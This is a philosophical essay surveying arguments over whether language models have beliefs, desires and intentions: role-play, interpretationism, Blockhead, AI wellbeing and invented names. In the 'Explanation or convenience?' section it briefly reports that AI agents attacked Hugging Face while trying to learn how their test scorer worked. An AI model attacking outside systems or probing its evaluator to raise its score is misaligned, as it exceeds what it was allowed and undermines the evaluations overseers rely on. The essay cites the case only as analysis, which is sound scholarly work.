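Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from how developers turn a model into a chatbot. They put a hidden text before the user's first message, which introduces a conversation with, say, a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the conversation in character. The user's messages can then change the character. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened some users and told others that it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues explain such behaviour by the many rogue computers and rejected lovers in the stories that models learn from. Their argument is:

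1. A chatbot says what some character would say in the conversation so far.
2. The model can produce many characters and has no voice of its own behind them.
3. Portraying a character's beliefs is different from having them.
4. Therefore, the beliefs that a chatbot seems to have belong to the character and not to the model.

A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may name France as the champions. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model believes this. They think it is playing the role of someone who tries to tell the truth and believes what a knowledgeable person would have believed after France won in 2018.

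The best evidence from those who argue that language models have no beliefs comes from a game of twenty questions. If the user regenerates the answer that reveals the object, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Developers could easily prevent this by letting the model write down an object at the start, where the user can't see it.

Regenerating a model's answer to a question about the capital of France will almost always give "Paris" again. Shanahan and colleagues use regeneration to distinguish two kinds of false statement. If the model is making something up, its answers will vary widely, but if it has the wrong information in its parameters, they will stay much the same.

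The role-play argument is less convincing for beliefs about facts than for desires or feelings. An actor can play a jealous husband without being jealous, but an actor who improvises a geography lesson and gets all the capitals right must know the capitals. Even playing a liar can take knowledge. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one of whom knows the car's mileage but not its age, while the other knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat them both, the dealer has to lie to each about a different thing, which requires keeping track of what each one knows. A defender of the argument could say that the model merely contains this information, as an encyclopedia might, but the role-play argument would then depend on the argument about word prediction.

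It also applies best to models trained only on text. Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on these, and accept that the distinction between a model and its characters may start to break down after reinforcement learning. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives an example of how persistent a trained character can be. When researchers told Google's model Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge, it called itself "Judge LawBot" and said it was an AI. When they steered it away from its default character, the Assistant, it called itself "Judgement" and didn't mention being an AI. Because the Assistant showed through another role, it seems more stable than a part in a play. The researchers' ability to remove it is only weak evidence that it was a part after all, since a brain injury can change a person's character too.

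Bibliotechnists must also deny that the characters have beliefs. Otherwise the computer would be running something with attitudes, even if that thing wasn't the model. They can say that the Assistant has beliefs only within a fiction, as Hamlet does. But unlike Hamlet, some chatbots can send emails, and the distinction between role and character then begins to seem less clear even to Shanahan and colleagues. Their concern is mainly safety, since a user who sends money to a fraudster loses it even if the fraudster was only a role.

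### Aiming at the truth

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) first argue that carrying information isn't enough for belief. We can learn which animals have passed from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals. They therefore reject the simple argument that models have beliefs because chatbots seem to know facts, such as the capital of France, and anyone who knows something believes it.

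They then grant, for the sake of argument, that states inside a model represent the world, and ask whether any of these states could be beliefs. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake if she isn't one, but someone who believes it has. Philosophers express this by saying that belief aims at truth. This leads to the following argument:

1. A state is a belief only if it is supposed to be true, so that being false makes it defective.
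2. The states inside a language model are only supposed to help it predict its training data.
3. A false state can do that as well as a true one.
4. Therefore, no state inside a language model is a belief.

Suppose most writers repeat the myth that the colour red makes bulls angry. A model that represented bulls as angered by red would predict this text better than one that represented them correctly. Its representation of bulls would be false, but that would not be a flaw for the purpose of predicting text.

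Hofweber and colleagues think this argument has force against models trained only to predict text, but not against all models. When developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states can acquire the further function of being true and so become beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text that developers selected because it was true, might have the same effect. Training it on text that just happened to be true would not be enough.

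Human raters, however, reward what they believe to be true, and they may believe the myth about bulls themselves. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that a similar question arises about people, since perception may connect us only with how things appear. Their reply works better when training uses a program to check a model's answers in mathematics, because the reward then doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of each answer.

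The argument would also rule out human beliefs if a state's purpose can only be what was rewarded in the process that shaped it. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, not for having true beliefs. A defender can answer that our ancestors' beliefs often helped them survive because those beliefs were true. But a model's information about the year of Shakespeare's birth may likewise have helped it predict text because the information was correct, as most of its training texts gave the right year.

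Shanahan, by contrast, thinks further training only skews the distribution that a model has learned. If an ordinary model would describe a controversial politician with either a compliment or an insult, training on human feedback might make it call him "a well-known politician" instead. We would then be asking the model which likely words the raters would approve of. In his supporting thought experiment, a vast number of raters train a model from nothing by approving random strings until, after a very long time, it resembles an ordinary one. He concludes that the finished product matters more than how people made it. A bibliotechnist who agrees can't easily also use the argument from the aim of belief, which depends on what training was for.

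If some models do have beliefs, it should be possible to say how strong the beliefs are. A model's probabilities are for words, not for the truth of propositions, but Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from one to the other. Ask the model whether p is the case, let A be the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "indeed", and let D be the total probability of all the ways of disagreeing. The strength of its belief in p is then

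A ÷ (A + D).

If A is 0.72, D is 0.08 and the remaining 0.2 goes to evasive answers, the result is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. The formula can't show that a model has beliefs, because it also gives a number for models trained only on text, which Hofweber and colleagues think generally have no beliefs. It would also give the wrong result for a model that lied.

### Explaining apparent beliefs away

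In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend attributing some mental states to chatbots against attempts to explain those states away. They begin by imagining a pen-pal we have written to all our lives but never met. If the letters showed knowledge, interests and a coherent view of the world, we would assume that the writer had a mind. They argue that it would be arbitrary to drop this assumption merely on learning that the writer was a machine, and that we would need evidence that the appearances were misleading. They examine two strategies for providing such evidence.

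The "robustness strategy" relies on models' failures. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that she has memorised the answers. Likewise, if a model fails at a task that should be easy for anything with a certain ability, we should become less confident that it has the ability.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that failures can have causes other than a lack of beliefs. Models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters, which is more like a problem with eyesight than with thinking. People also make predictable mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that these people have no beliefs about the Bible.

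The "etiological strategy" relies on how a model works or how developers trained it. In one version, beliefs are superfluous because word prediction already explains the output. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and word prediction is the better one. The explanations may not compete, because explaining someone's behaviour by her brain cells doesn't normally rule out explaining it by her beliefs. Similarly, completing "2 + 2 =" is both a word-prediction task and an arithmetic problem, so a model might learn arithmetic to predict words. Word prediction may be the simpler explanation, but it would fit any output, so it doesn't tell us what the model will do next.

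In the other version, something about a model's history or construction excludes mental states. Bender and her co-authors, for instance, argue that a language model can't represent a reader's state of mind, partly because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues think a model might learn to represent people's thoughts anyway, especially when developers train it on human preferences. They add that cognitive science is too young for anyone to be confident about what sort of history a mind requires.

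Critics accuse both strategies of begging the question by assuming what their opponents deny. Whether a model's failure counts against its having beliefs depends on what belief requires. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is essential to belief, models may well have no beliefs, but if responding sensibly to the situation is enough, even a chess computer may have some. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) makes the related point that many strict definitions would exclude beliefs that people actually hold.

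The accusation is too sweeping. Almost any argument has a premise that its opponents would like to reject, and Shanahan supports his by appealing to how we use the word "belief" for people and animals. Grzankowski and colleagues also accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors could be strong evidence against a mental state. But they are right that we need a theory of what beliefs are before an isolated mistake or a description of the mechanism can settle whether models have them.

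Their own position, "modest inflationism", is that we may cautiously attribute undemanding mental states to models, but should be much more reluctant to attribute demanding ones, such as consciousness and moral agency. They accept, for instance, that a model's training on people's descriptions of their experiences is plausibly a complete explanation of its reports of conscious experience. Belief and desire are undemanding on some accounts, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, which requires only an inner representation with the right role in causing behaviour.

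Fodor's account may be wrong about human belief, which could involve more than his conditions require. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the conditions would still pick out a real but simpler kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief". Their working hypothesis is that models sometimes have F-beliefs. Testing this requires evidence about what happens inside models, which their paper doesn't set out to provide.

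They also treat ordinary people's readiness to say that chatbots believe things as evidence about what "belief" means, though they think science could overturn that evidence. This seems the weakest part of their case. People see agents even in clouds, and some who say that a chatbot believes something may not mean it literally. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes an account on which users make believe that a chatbot has beliefs and intentions so that they can treat its output as testimony. On this account, users do so without thinking about it, much as someone can point out Orion's belt without supposing that there is a hunter in the sky.

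### The chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, takes a position between denying that chatbots have attitudes and treating them as people. He adopts an interpretationist theory because it gives chatbots the best chance of having attitudes, then argues that even on this theory they have very few desires.

Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It added that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a woman called Sally should go there if she wanted to see where he was married. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. He admits that ChatGPT answered Paris in another trial, and that models are sometimes too incoherent to interpret, but he still concludes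 that they have millions of beliefs.

Frankish argues that desires are different, because a chatbot has no needs. People inform and warn each other because they are social creatures who depend on cooperation, but a chatbot gains nothing by informing anyone. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys winning. In his view, a chatbot wants only to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player receives text and must give a cooperative reply, meaning one that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The user can change the rules, for example by asking for verse. So when ChatGPT mentions Berdychiv, it is making what it believes is a good move in the game, not telling anyone about Balzac.

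Frankish argues that we shouldn't say the same about people, because what they say is connected with everything else they do, and we need many more desires to explain all of it. This answer makes his position harder to defend for models that use tools. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, and it edits the code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. We can predict that it will keep editing if we attribute to it a wish to make the tests pass, but not if we attribute only a wish to chat. Frankish could extend the game to include such moves, but then playing it would involve pursuing many goals outside the conversation. He can't rule out those goals just because the model has no needs, since he allows the chess computer a desire and it has no needs either.

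Frankish considers whether a chatbot's beliefs might be about the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" rather than about Balzac. The chatbot has beliefs under either description. Frankish suspects that both descriptions would predict the same replies, in which case an interpretationist would regard them as two ways of saying the same thing.

### What bibliotechnists have to deny

Frankish's view is incompatible with bibliotechnism, even though he thinks that chatbots tell us nothing and want almost nothing. Even a single desire to chat is an attitude, and so are F-beliefs if they are beliefs at all. Anyone who accepts that chatbots have either must reject bibliotechnism's claim that language models have no attitudes of their own.

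None of the arguments against belief fully supports bibliotechnism. The argument from the aim of belief would rule out beliefs about both words and the world, but only in models without the further training that most chatbots get. It doesn't rule out desires, because desires aren't supposed to be true, and neither does Shanahan's requirement that believers be able to check what they say. Ruling out beliefs would also rule out intentions, on the common account that a person forms an intention only if they have a suitable belief and a suitable desire. The role-play argument is the only one that covers beliefs, desires and intentions together, so its success would help bibliotechnists most, but it is least convincing where a model gives the same correct answer in every role.

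A bibliotechnist could instead insist that F-beliefs and the desire to chat are too minimal to count as attitudes. But a stricter standard risks excluding animals such as spiders. A standard based on needs and contact with the world would include a spider, which has needs and can find out whether there is a fly in its web by going to look. It would exclude a simple chatbot, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a model that can run a program to find out whether it was right.

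## The interpretationist case that language models have beliefs

Interpretationists start from what a language model does, whereas most arguments that models have no beliefs start from what a model computes, how developers trained it or what it lacks. They hold that whether a system has attitudes such as beliefs depends only on how well those attitudes would explain its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald think this gives some interpretationists a good case that language models have attitudes, and that this case doesn't depend on the names that models invent.

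### The origins of the theory

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out much of the theory behind interpretationism in a 1971 paper that discusses chess computers. An opponent could try to predict the computer's next move from the physical state of its circuits or from its program, but either would take far too long. It is much easier to suppose that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then look for its best move. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his claim that any system whose behaviour the method predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

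Donald Davidson reached a similar view by asking, in a 1973 paper, how we could come to understand a speaker whose language we don't know. Suppose a stranger often says "es regnet". We could work out what the words meant if we knew what she believed, or what she believed if we knew what they meant, but we start out knowing neither. Davidson proposed that we assume she is mostly right about her surroundings and mostly consistent, then look for the combination of meanings and beliefs that makes the best sense of everything she says and does. If she says "es regnet" mainly when it rains, she probably means that it is raining and believes it. Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about her beliefs in this way.

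Dennett's version of interpretationism is easier to apply to a chatbot than Davidson's. Davidson's interpreter can see the rain that a stranger is talking about, whereas a chatbot that only exchanges text shares no surroundings with its users. An interpretationist who follows Davidson could therefore doubt that such a chatbot has beliefs about the weather.

The computer scientist John McCarthy applied the idea to machines in 1979. He thought it legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person", and useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. Few people would find this attribution useful, because a thermostat is easy to understand without it.

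### Apples, coffee and ELIZA

Lederman and Mahowald use three criteria to decide whether a hypothesis explains behaviour well:

1. Accuracy: its predictions are accurate enough.
2. Power: it makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances, which we can specify without relying on the hypothesis itself.
3. Tractability: its predictions are easy to derive.

A hypothesis has to do well enough on the three taken together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. How well it has to do may depend on what other explanations are available.

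An ancient thinker might have said that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. This explanation is easy to use but has almost no power, because the only sign that the apple wants to fall is that it falls. If we add an independent sign of the desire, such as ripeness, we will be wrong about the ripe apples that stay on the tree. Explaining the fall by gravity takes more work, but it covers every apple at every height. We can use it to calculate, for example, that an apple that comes loose three metres up will land after about 0.8 seconds.

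Suppose a woman buys a cup of coffee because she wants coffee and believes buying a cup is the best way to get it. From these attitudes, we can predict that she won't want more after drinking a lot, that she may want some tomorrow, and that she will go elsewhere if she hears the café's machine is broken. A complete description of her atoms would give more accurate predictions and cover more of her behaviour, but nobody could use it to decide whether to offer her a cup. Attitudes don't explain her digestion or her shivering, and they lead to wrong predictions about slips of the tongue. Interpretationists still count her as having attitudes because those attitudes explain enough of what she does.

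Under interpretationism, something can lack beliefs even if people think it has them. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by matching words in the user's sentences to stock replies. A user who wrote about his mother might read "Tell me more about your family." After an hour of such replies, he might be sure that ELIZA was curious about his family. Lederman and Mahowald say he would be wrong, because treating ELIZA as a lookup table gives a more accurate and more powerful explanation. A program that matches words this way may also ask for more about his family when he writes "My boss calls necessity the mother of invention." We would expect this mistake from a lookup table, but not from a program that was curious about his family.

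The theory is attractive partly because people attributed beliefs to each other, reasonably and correctly, long before they knew what brains did. It would also be strange to deny that aliens had beliefs merely because they lacked neurons. But philosophers who think that beliefs require inner representations regard good predictions as at most evidence of beliefs.

### What a model seems to believe about Lu

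In Lederman and Mahowald's main example, a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's features. The model might answer that Lu is a human who does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French.

One correct explanation of this answer is that training gave the model parameters that produce these sentences from this prompt. In principle, someone with the parameters could calculate the probability of every possible next word after any prompt, including prompts that make no sense. But a model with 100 billion parameters may do about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each piece of a word. At one per second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to reach the first piece of the answer.

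The other explanation is that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such people. This doesn't predict the exact wording, and it doesn't explain mistakes such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". But it takes only a few seconds to apply, and it predicts answers to questions nobody has asked yet, such as whether Lu could help to translate a letter by Napoleon. Like any explanation that appeals to beliefs, it also has to include a desire, in this case something like a wish to answer truthfully.

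A rough version of the first explanation is nearly as quick to use: the model mentions office hours because texts about professors often do. If the user then adds that Lu retired last month and has moved to a farm, the rough version still suggests office hours, since the conversation still describes a professor. We could refine it by adding that texts about retired professors rarely mention office hours, but we would need further refinements for a professor on sabbatical or in prison. To know which refinement to make, we would have to work out what someone who believed the prompt would conclude about Lu, and we would then be relying on the explanation by belief.

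Lederman and Mahowald argue that simple text generators don't present this problem, because people can see fairly easily why an n-gram model, for example, produced a particular word. Researchers can now learn a good deal about what happens inside a language model, but their methods often involve training other complicated models. Lederman and Mahowald compare the results to neuroscience. They don't expect such research to undermine the interpretationist case, just as learning more about the brain wouldn't show that people have no beliefs. Their expectation is reasonable but could turn out to be wrong. If researchers found a description of a model's workings that was as quick to use as talk of beliefs and more accurate, the interpretationist case would fail for that model, as it does for ELIZA.

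A bibliotechnist who accepts interpretationism has a better rival explanation, which Lederman and Mahowald don't discuss. On this explanation, the model produces what a well-informed person would write about Lu. This is as easy to use as explaining the output by the model's beliefs, and it gives the same predictions, but the beliefs belong to an imaginary writer. Supporters of the role-play argument would prefer it because it also covers cases where a user asks the model to answer as a confused or dishonest writer would.

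An interpretationist can reply that the difference between having beliefs and saying what an imaginary writer with those beliefs would say is one of wording. If a librarian always said what a well-informed person would say, we would call her well informed. This reply is convincing as long as the imaginary writer stays the same, but when a new prompt changes the writer, it is less clear which beliefs to attribute to the model. On the other hand, appealing to an imaginary writer explains less of a model's behaviour when developers reward it for solving problems, because it may then do things that people who write about such problems don't do. Predicting its behaviour would require describing what that model tends to aim at, rather than what people write.

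### When the model makes something up

Suppose the model now says that Lu teaches at Harvard, though nothing in the conversation suggests this. Engineers call this a hallucination. Lederman and Mahowald think it can still be useful to attribute this false belief to the model, because we can then predict that it will go on to say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. We explain people's behaviour by their false beliefs in the same way.

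People invent facts too. Grzankowski and colleagues describe experiments in which people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Later, many of them confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. The usual explanation is that related words activate each other in memory. The false memory didn't come from a belief, but once someone has it, we can suppose she believes "sleep" was on the list and predict that she will bet it was.

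She will probably still remember "sleep" tomorrow, but if the user starts a new conversation, the model may put Lu at Yale, since it had no evidence for Harvard in the first place. Within the first conversation, the model calculates its next answer from text that includes the word "Harvard", which may be all that keeps the answers consistent. If there is a belief about Harvard, it seems to exist only in that conversation.

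In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that when we talk to a chatbot, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. On this view, one such entity could believe that Lu is at Harvard while another, running on the same parameters, believes that Lu is at Yale, without either being inconsistent. This preserves the belief-based explanation but makes it less powerful, since we would have to find out what each new entity believed.

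Answers can also be too inconsistent for a belief to explain them. Suppose a model is asked 20 yes-or-no questions about Lu, all of which should have the same answer if Lu teaches at Harvard. If 19 answers fit, the supposed belief predicts them well. If only ten fit, it predicts them no better than a coin toss. Lederman and Mahowald say that if the answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the hypothesis that the model has the belief would at some point become too inaccurate or too weak. If its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald don't say where that point lies, and would presumably find it hard to say for people too.

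*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that it is often helpful to treat models as having beliefs and desires. But it warns that identifying them can be much harder in models than in people or animals, because what a model seems to believe changes easily with context. A model may also take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. If a prompt says that Lu's university has burned down, we can't easily tell whether the model's next answer expresses a belief about a fire or continues a story about one.

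### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine in 1981 that comes close to being a library that talks. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. When someone types a first line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the second line. After the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that Block intended the machine, nicknamed Blockhead, as a counterexample to the Turing test, which uses conversation to test for intelligence. But it raises a similar problem for interpretationism:

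1. The hypothesis that Blockhead has beliefs would explain its side of a conversation as well as it would explain a person's.
2. Blockhead has no beliefs, because it only looks up lines that other people wrote.
3. Therefore, a system can lack beliefs even if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well.

Interpretationists who use Lederman and Mahowald's criteria can't easily treat Blockhead like ELIZA and say that the lookup table is the better explanation. ELIZA's table is short, and we can use it to predict ELIZA's mistakes. Blockhead makes no mistakes until the hour runs out, and its table is far too long for anyone to use. If each word in a 500-word conversation allowed just two sensible choices, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰ conversations, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So we would have to predict Blockhead's answers by asking what a sensible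 person would say.

They could instead accept that Blockhead would have beliefs. This sounds absurd, but our intuitions about a machine nobody could ever build may not be reliable. We probably imagine something like a large filing cabinet, and no filing cabinet could do what Blockhead does.

A more plausible answer is that the beliefs that explain Blockhead's conversation belong to its programmers, who considered every exchange in advance and chose a sensible reply. If so, good predictions are not enough for belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe William Child's distinction between pure interpretationists, who think that being interpretable as having a belief is sufficient for having it, and supplemented interpretationists, who think it is sufficient only under certain background conditions. Dennett, for example, wanted to avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, so he required that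 attributing beliefs explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Blockhead seems to call for a further condition, perhaps that nobody else worked out the system's answers beforehand.

Language models are not literally Blockheads. They memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the amount they can memorise is limited and that they produce text absent from their training data. They are also vastly smaller than a Blockhead's lookup table. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. To hold so many different conversations with so little storage, a model has to compute its answers using methods that apply to many cases.

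More important, nobody wrote the answers about Lu in advance. The programmers' beliefs explain each of Blockhead's replies, but no programmer or author had any beliefs about Lu, whom the user may have just invented. Many people had beliefs about professors, and the model's answers depend on what they wrote, but the model itself combined this information with the prompt. This makes a language model different from Blockhead, which fits the comparison with a library almost perfectly.

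Millière and Buckner also describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who thinks that models succeed mostly on tasks that resemble their training examples. This sceptic can point to cases in which a superficial change in a task's wording makes a model's performance collapse. Interpretationists should take this seriously even if they don't care how a model works inside, because a hypothesis that predicts behaviour only in familiar cases has little power. How closely a model resembles Blockhead therefore depends partly on how far its apparent beliefs carry over to unfamiliar cases, which may vary by subject.

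### Explanation or convenience?

People who work with models already explain the models' behaviour by citing the models' goals. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI's agents (in the software industry's sense) attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the research organisation METR explained in August that they did so because they were trying to understand how the program that scored their test worked.

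An explanation like this could be as empty as saying that an apple falls because it wants to. Once we know what a system did, we can always name a goal that fits. The goal explains something only if we can also use it to predict what the system would do in other circumstances. A system that wanted to know how a scorer worked should read the scorer's code if it got the chance, and should turn to other things once it had found out. If it did neither, attributing that goal to it would only redescribe what it had already done.

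Explaining a model's behaviour by its goals is still useful, even though training rewarded behaviour that led to high scores. Evolution explains why people like sugar, but we still need to know that someone likes sugar to predict that she will choose cake over crackers.

*Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) argues that AI researchers tend to use words for intentions and beliefs loosely and metaphorically, and that this hides how little they have explained. Interpretationists can agree with much of this. Tractability, or convenience, is one of their criteria for a good explanation, but a convenient explanation is still bad if it is inaccurate or makes few predictions.

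The more basic objection is that even a good explanation of this sort doesn't show that a model has real beliefs. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* argues that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that a system has a quasi-belief under exactly the conditions in which interpretationists say it has a belief. Chalmers stipulates what the new word means and makes no claim about what belief is. Congdon's example is that Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important.

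Bibliotechnists could grant that models have quasi-beliefs about Lu and quasi-desires to answer questions, and still deny that models have attitudes. But they could no longer object that talk of beliefs fails to explain what models do, and they would have to say what real beliefs have that quasi-beliefs lack.

### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, tentatively defend a much stronger conclusion than Lederman and Mahowald do. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that ChatGPT is a linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They don't rely on interpretationism or any other theory of mind. Their argument starts from everyday observation:

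1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, for instance, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. Whatever reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it.
3. Answering is an action, actions require intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals.
4. Therefore, ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

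Cappelen and Dever say they are neutral on whether the links in the second and third steps hold because of the nature of the mind. Their argument only needs the links to be reasonable inferences, as when we see someone act and conclude that she intended something.

A bibliotechnist will reject the first step as a loose way of speaking, like saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that people who say ChatGPT understands questions are neither speaking loosely nor pretending. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, people can mean what they say literally and still be wrong, as ELIZA's users may have been. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria offer a way to distinguish ELIZA from ChatGPT without first assuming that either understands anything.

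Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive when they criticise the usual replies. They call the step from "text predictor" to "just a text predictor" the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just that. Like Grzankowski and colleagues, they also object to treating poor performance as proof that a system has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but everyone agrees that they have minds. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans are mindless because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

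An interpretationist can't fully agree with them here, because interpretationism implies that a system whose failures were common and disorderly enough would have no beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which examines both what models represent internally and how they are disposed to act. According to Millière and Buckner, they conclude that there are strong reasons to think models have robust inner representations, but that it is debatable whether these amount to full beliefs, because a model's output can change so much from one prompt to another. A system could therefore meet one theory's requirements for belief but not another's, since it could represent something internally without acting on it as consistently as interpretationists look for.

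### From desires to wellbeing

If a model has desires, it may seem to follow that things can go well or badly for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for something like this, though about a larger system they call a language agent. It consists of a language model and a program that stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as English sentences and feeds the relevant ones back to the model. They say a language model by itself can't form memories or carry out long-term plans.

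Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example comes from a 2023 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party, and included their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that this behaviour would be very hard to explain without the goal, because little else connects all those conversations. An interpretationist should therefore say that the agent wanted to hold a party, even though people had written that goal into its description.

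According to one leading theory of wellbeing, a life goes better the more its owner's desires are satisfied. If the agent really wants a party, this theory implies that the agent is better off if the party takes place. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that whatever has wellbeing matters morally, so we would have to consider its interests when deciding what to do. They think our uncertainty about whether existing systems have wellbeing is enough to require a dramatic change in how we treat such systems, though they don't claim to have proved that any of them do.

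Someone could accept that machines have desires but deny that satisfying them makes the machines better off. By interpretationist standards, even a chess computer may want to win, if attributing that desire to it is the best way to predict its moves. Yet few people think that it is worse off when it loses. One might conclude that the theory of wellbeing was never meant to cover such desires, or that a being must be conscious for anything to be good or bad for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that wellbeing requires consciousness. Some philosophers think that even desire requires it, because to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. On that theory, an agent without feelings could organise a party without wanting it to happen.

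Lederman and Mahowald are sceptical that language models are conscious, and Cappelen and Dever decline to discuss the question. So neither defence of attitudes in models shows by itself that people have moral obligations to models. Rejecting bibliotechnism has moral consequences only when combined with a theory of wellbeing, and the choice of theory then matters more than whether the model has a particular belief.

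## Newly invented names and what they refer to

Interpretationists can argue from almost anything a model does well, but Lederman and Mahowald also give a narrower argument that starts from names a model makes up. The name "Shakespeare" in a model's output can inherit its reference from the people who wrote the training data, but a newly invented name can't, because nobody has used it before for the thing it seems to name. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

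On the standard theory, which goes back to Kripke, introducing a new name requires an intention to use it for a particular individual. Someone who names a hedgehog Napoleon, for example, intends to use the name for that hedgehog. Bibliotechnists deny that models have intentions. When a model invents a name, they therefore have to find a suitable intention in some person, explain how the name could refer without one, or deny that it refers.

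### Marion Starlight

In one task, Lederman and Mahowald had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, pick a historical person and make up an unrelated name for them. It had to give facts about the person but keep the real name secret while the user tried to guess it. ChatGPT wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy and played a critical role in the French Revolution. It added that Starlight grew paranoid, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, which oversaw the Reign of Terror, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, the revolt that ended the Terror. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre, who was guillotined in July 1794.

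By Lederman and Mahowald's definition, the model succeeds only if no occurrence of "Marion Starlight" in its training data refers to Robespierre, though the name may occur there for somebody else. In their preprint, they call it plausible that GPT-4 met this condition, and suggest that future work could check this with models trained on controlled collections of text. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, but some research groups release a model together with its data. Anyone could give the task to such a model and search the data for the name.

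A search wouldn't show when the model chose Robespierre. Nothing in the task made it write down its choice, so it may not have chosen anyone when it first used the name, like the chatbot playing twenty questions. After writing that Marion Starlight was born in the eighteenth century, it could still have gone on to describe Mozart. Researchers could test this by regenerating the rest of the answer a hundred times from that point. If 95 of the continuations described Robespierre, it would be reasonable to say that the name referred to him from the start. If they described twenty different people, the first "Marion Starlight" probably referred to nobody, and the name came to refer to someone only later, if at all. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can settle whom the name refers to by writing "Robespierre" there first.

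### Naming the parts of a new picture

The other task asks a model to draw a new picture out of text characters, name some of its parts and describe the picture using those names. Suppose that a model draws this:

```
    *
   / \
  /___\    ~ ~ ~
```

GPT-4 draws a scene, then names the star above the tent Tarn and the wave nearest the tent Velloe. Lederman and Mahowald consider this a stronger example than the one about Robespierre. People had written about Robespierre for two centuries before GPT-4 did, but nobody could have referred to this star before the model drew it.

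Lederman and Mahowald don't report giving the picture task to a model. In the published paper, they describe it as solidly within models' capabilities, based on other people's experiments. In the preprint, however, they had written that it would take much more work to establish how reliably models can do this. They assumed success for the sake of argument and added that failure would be interesting too.

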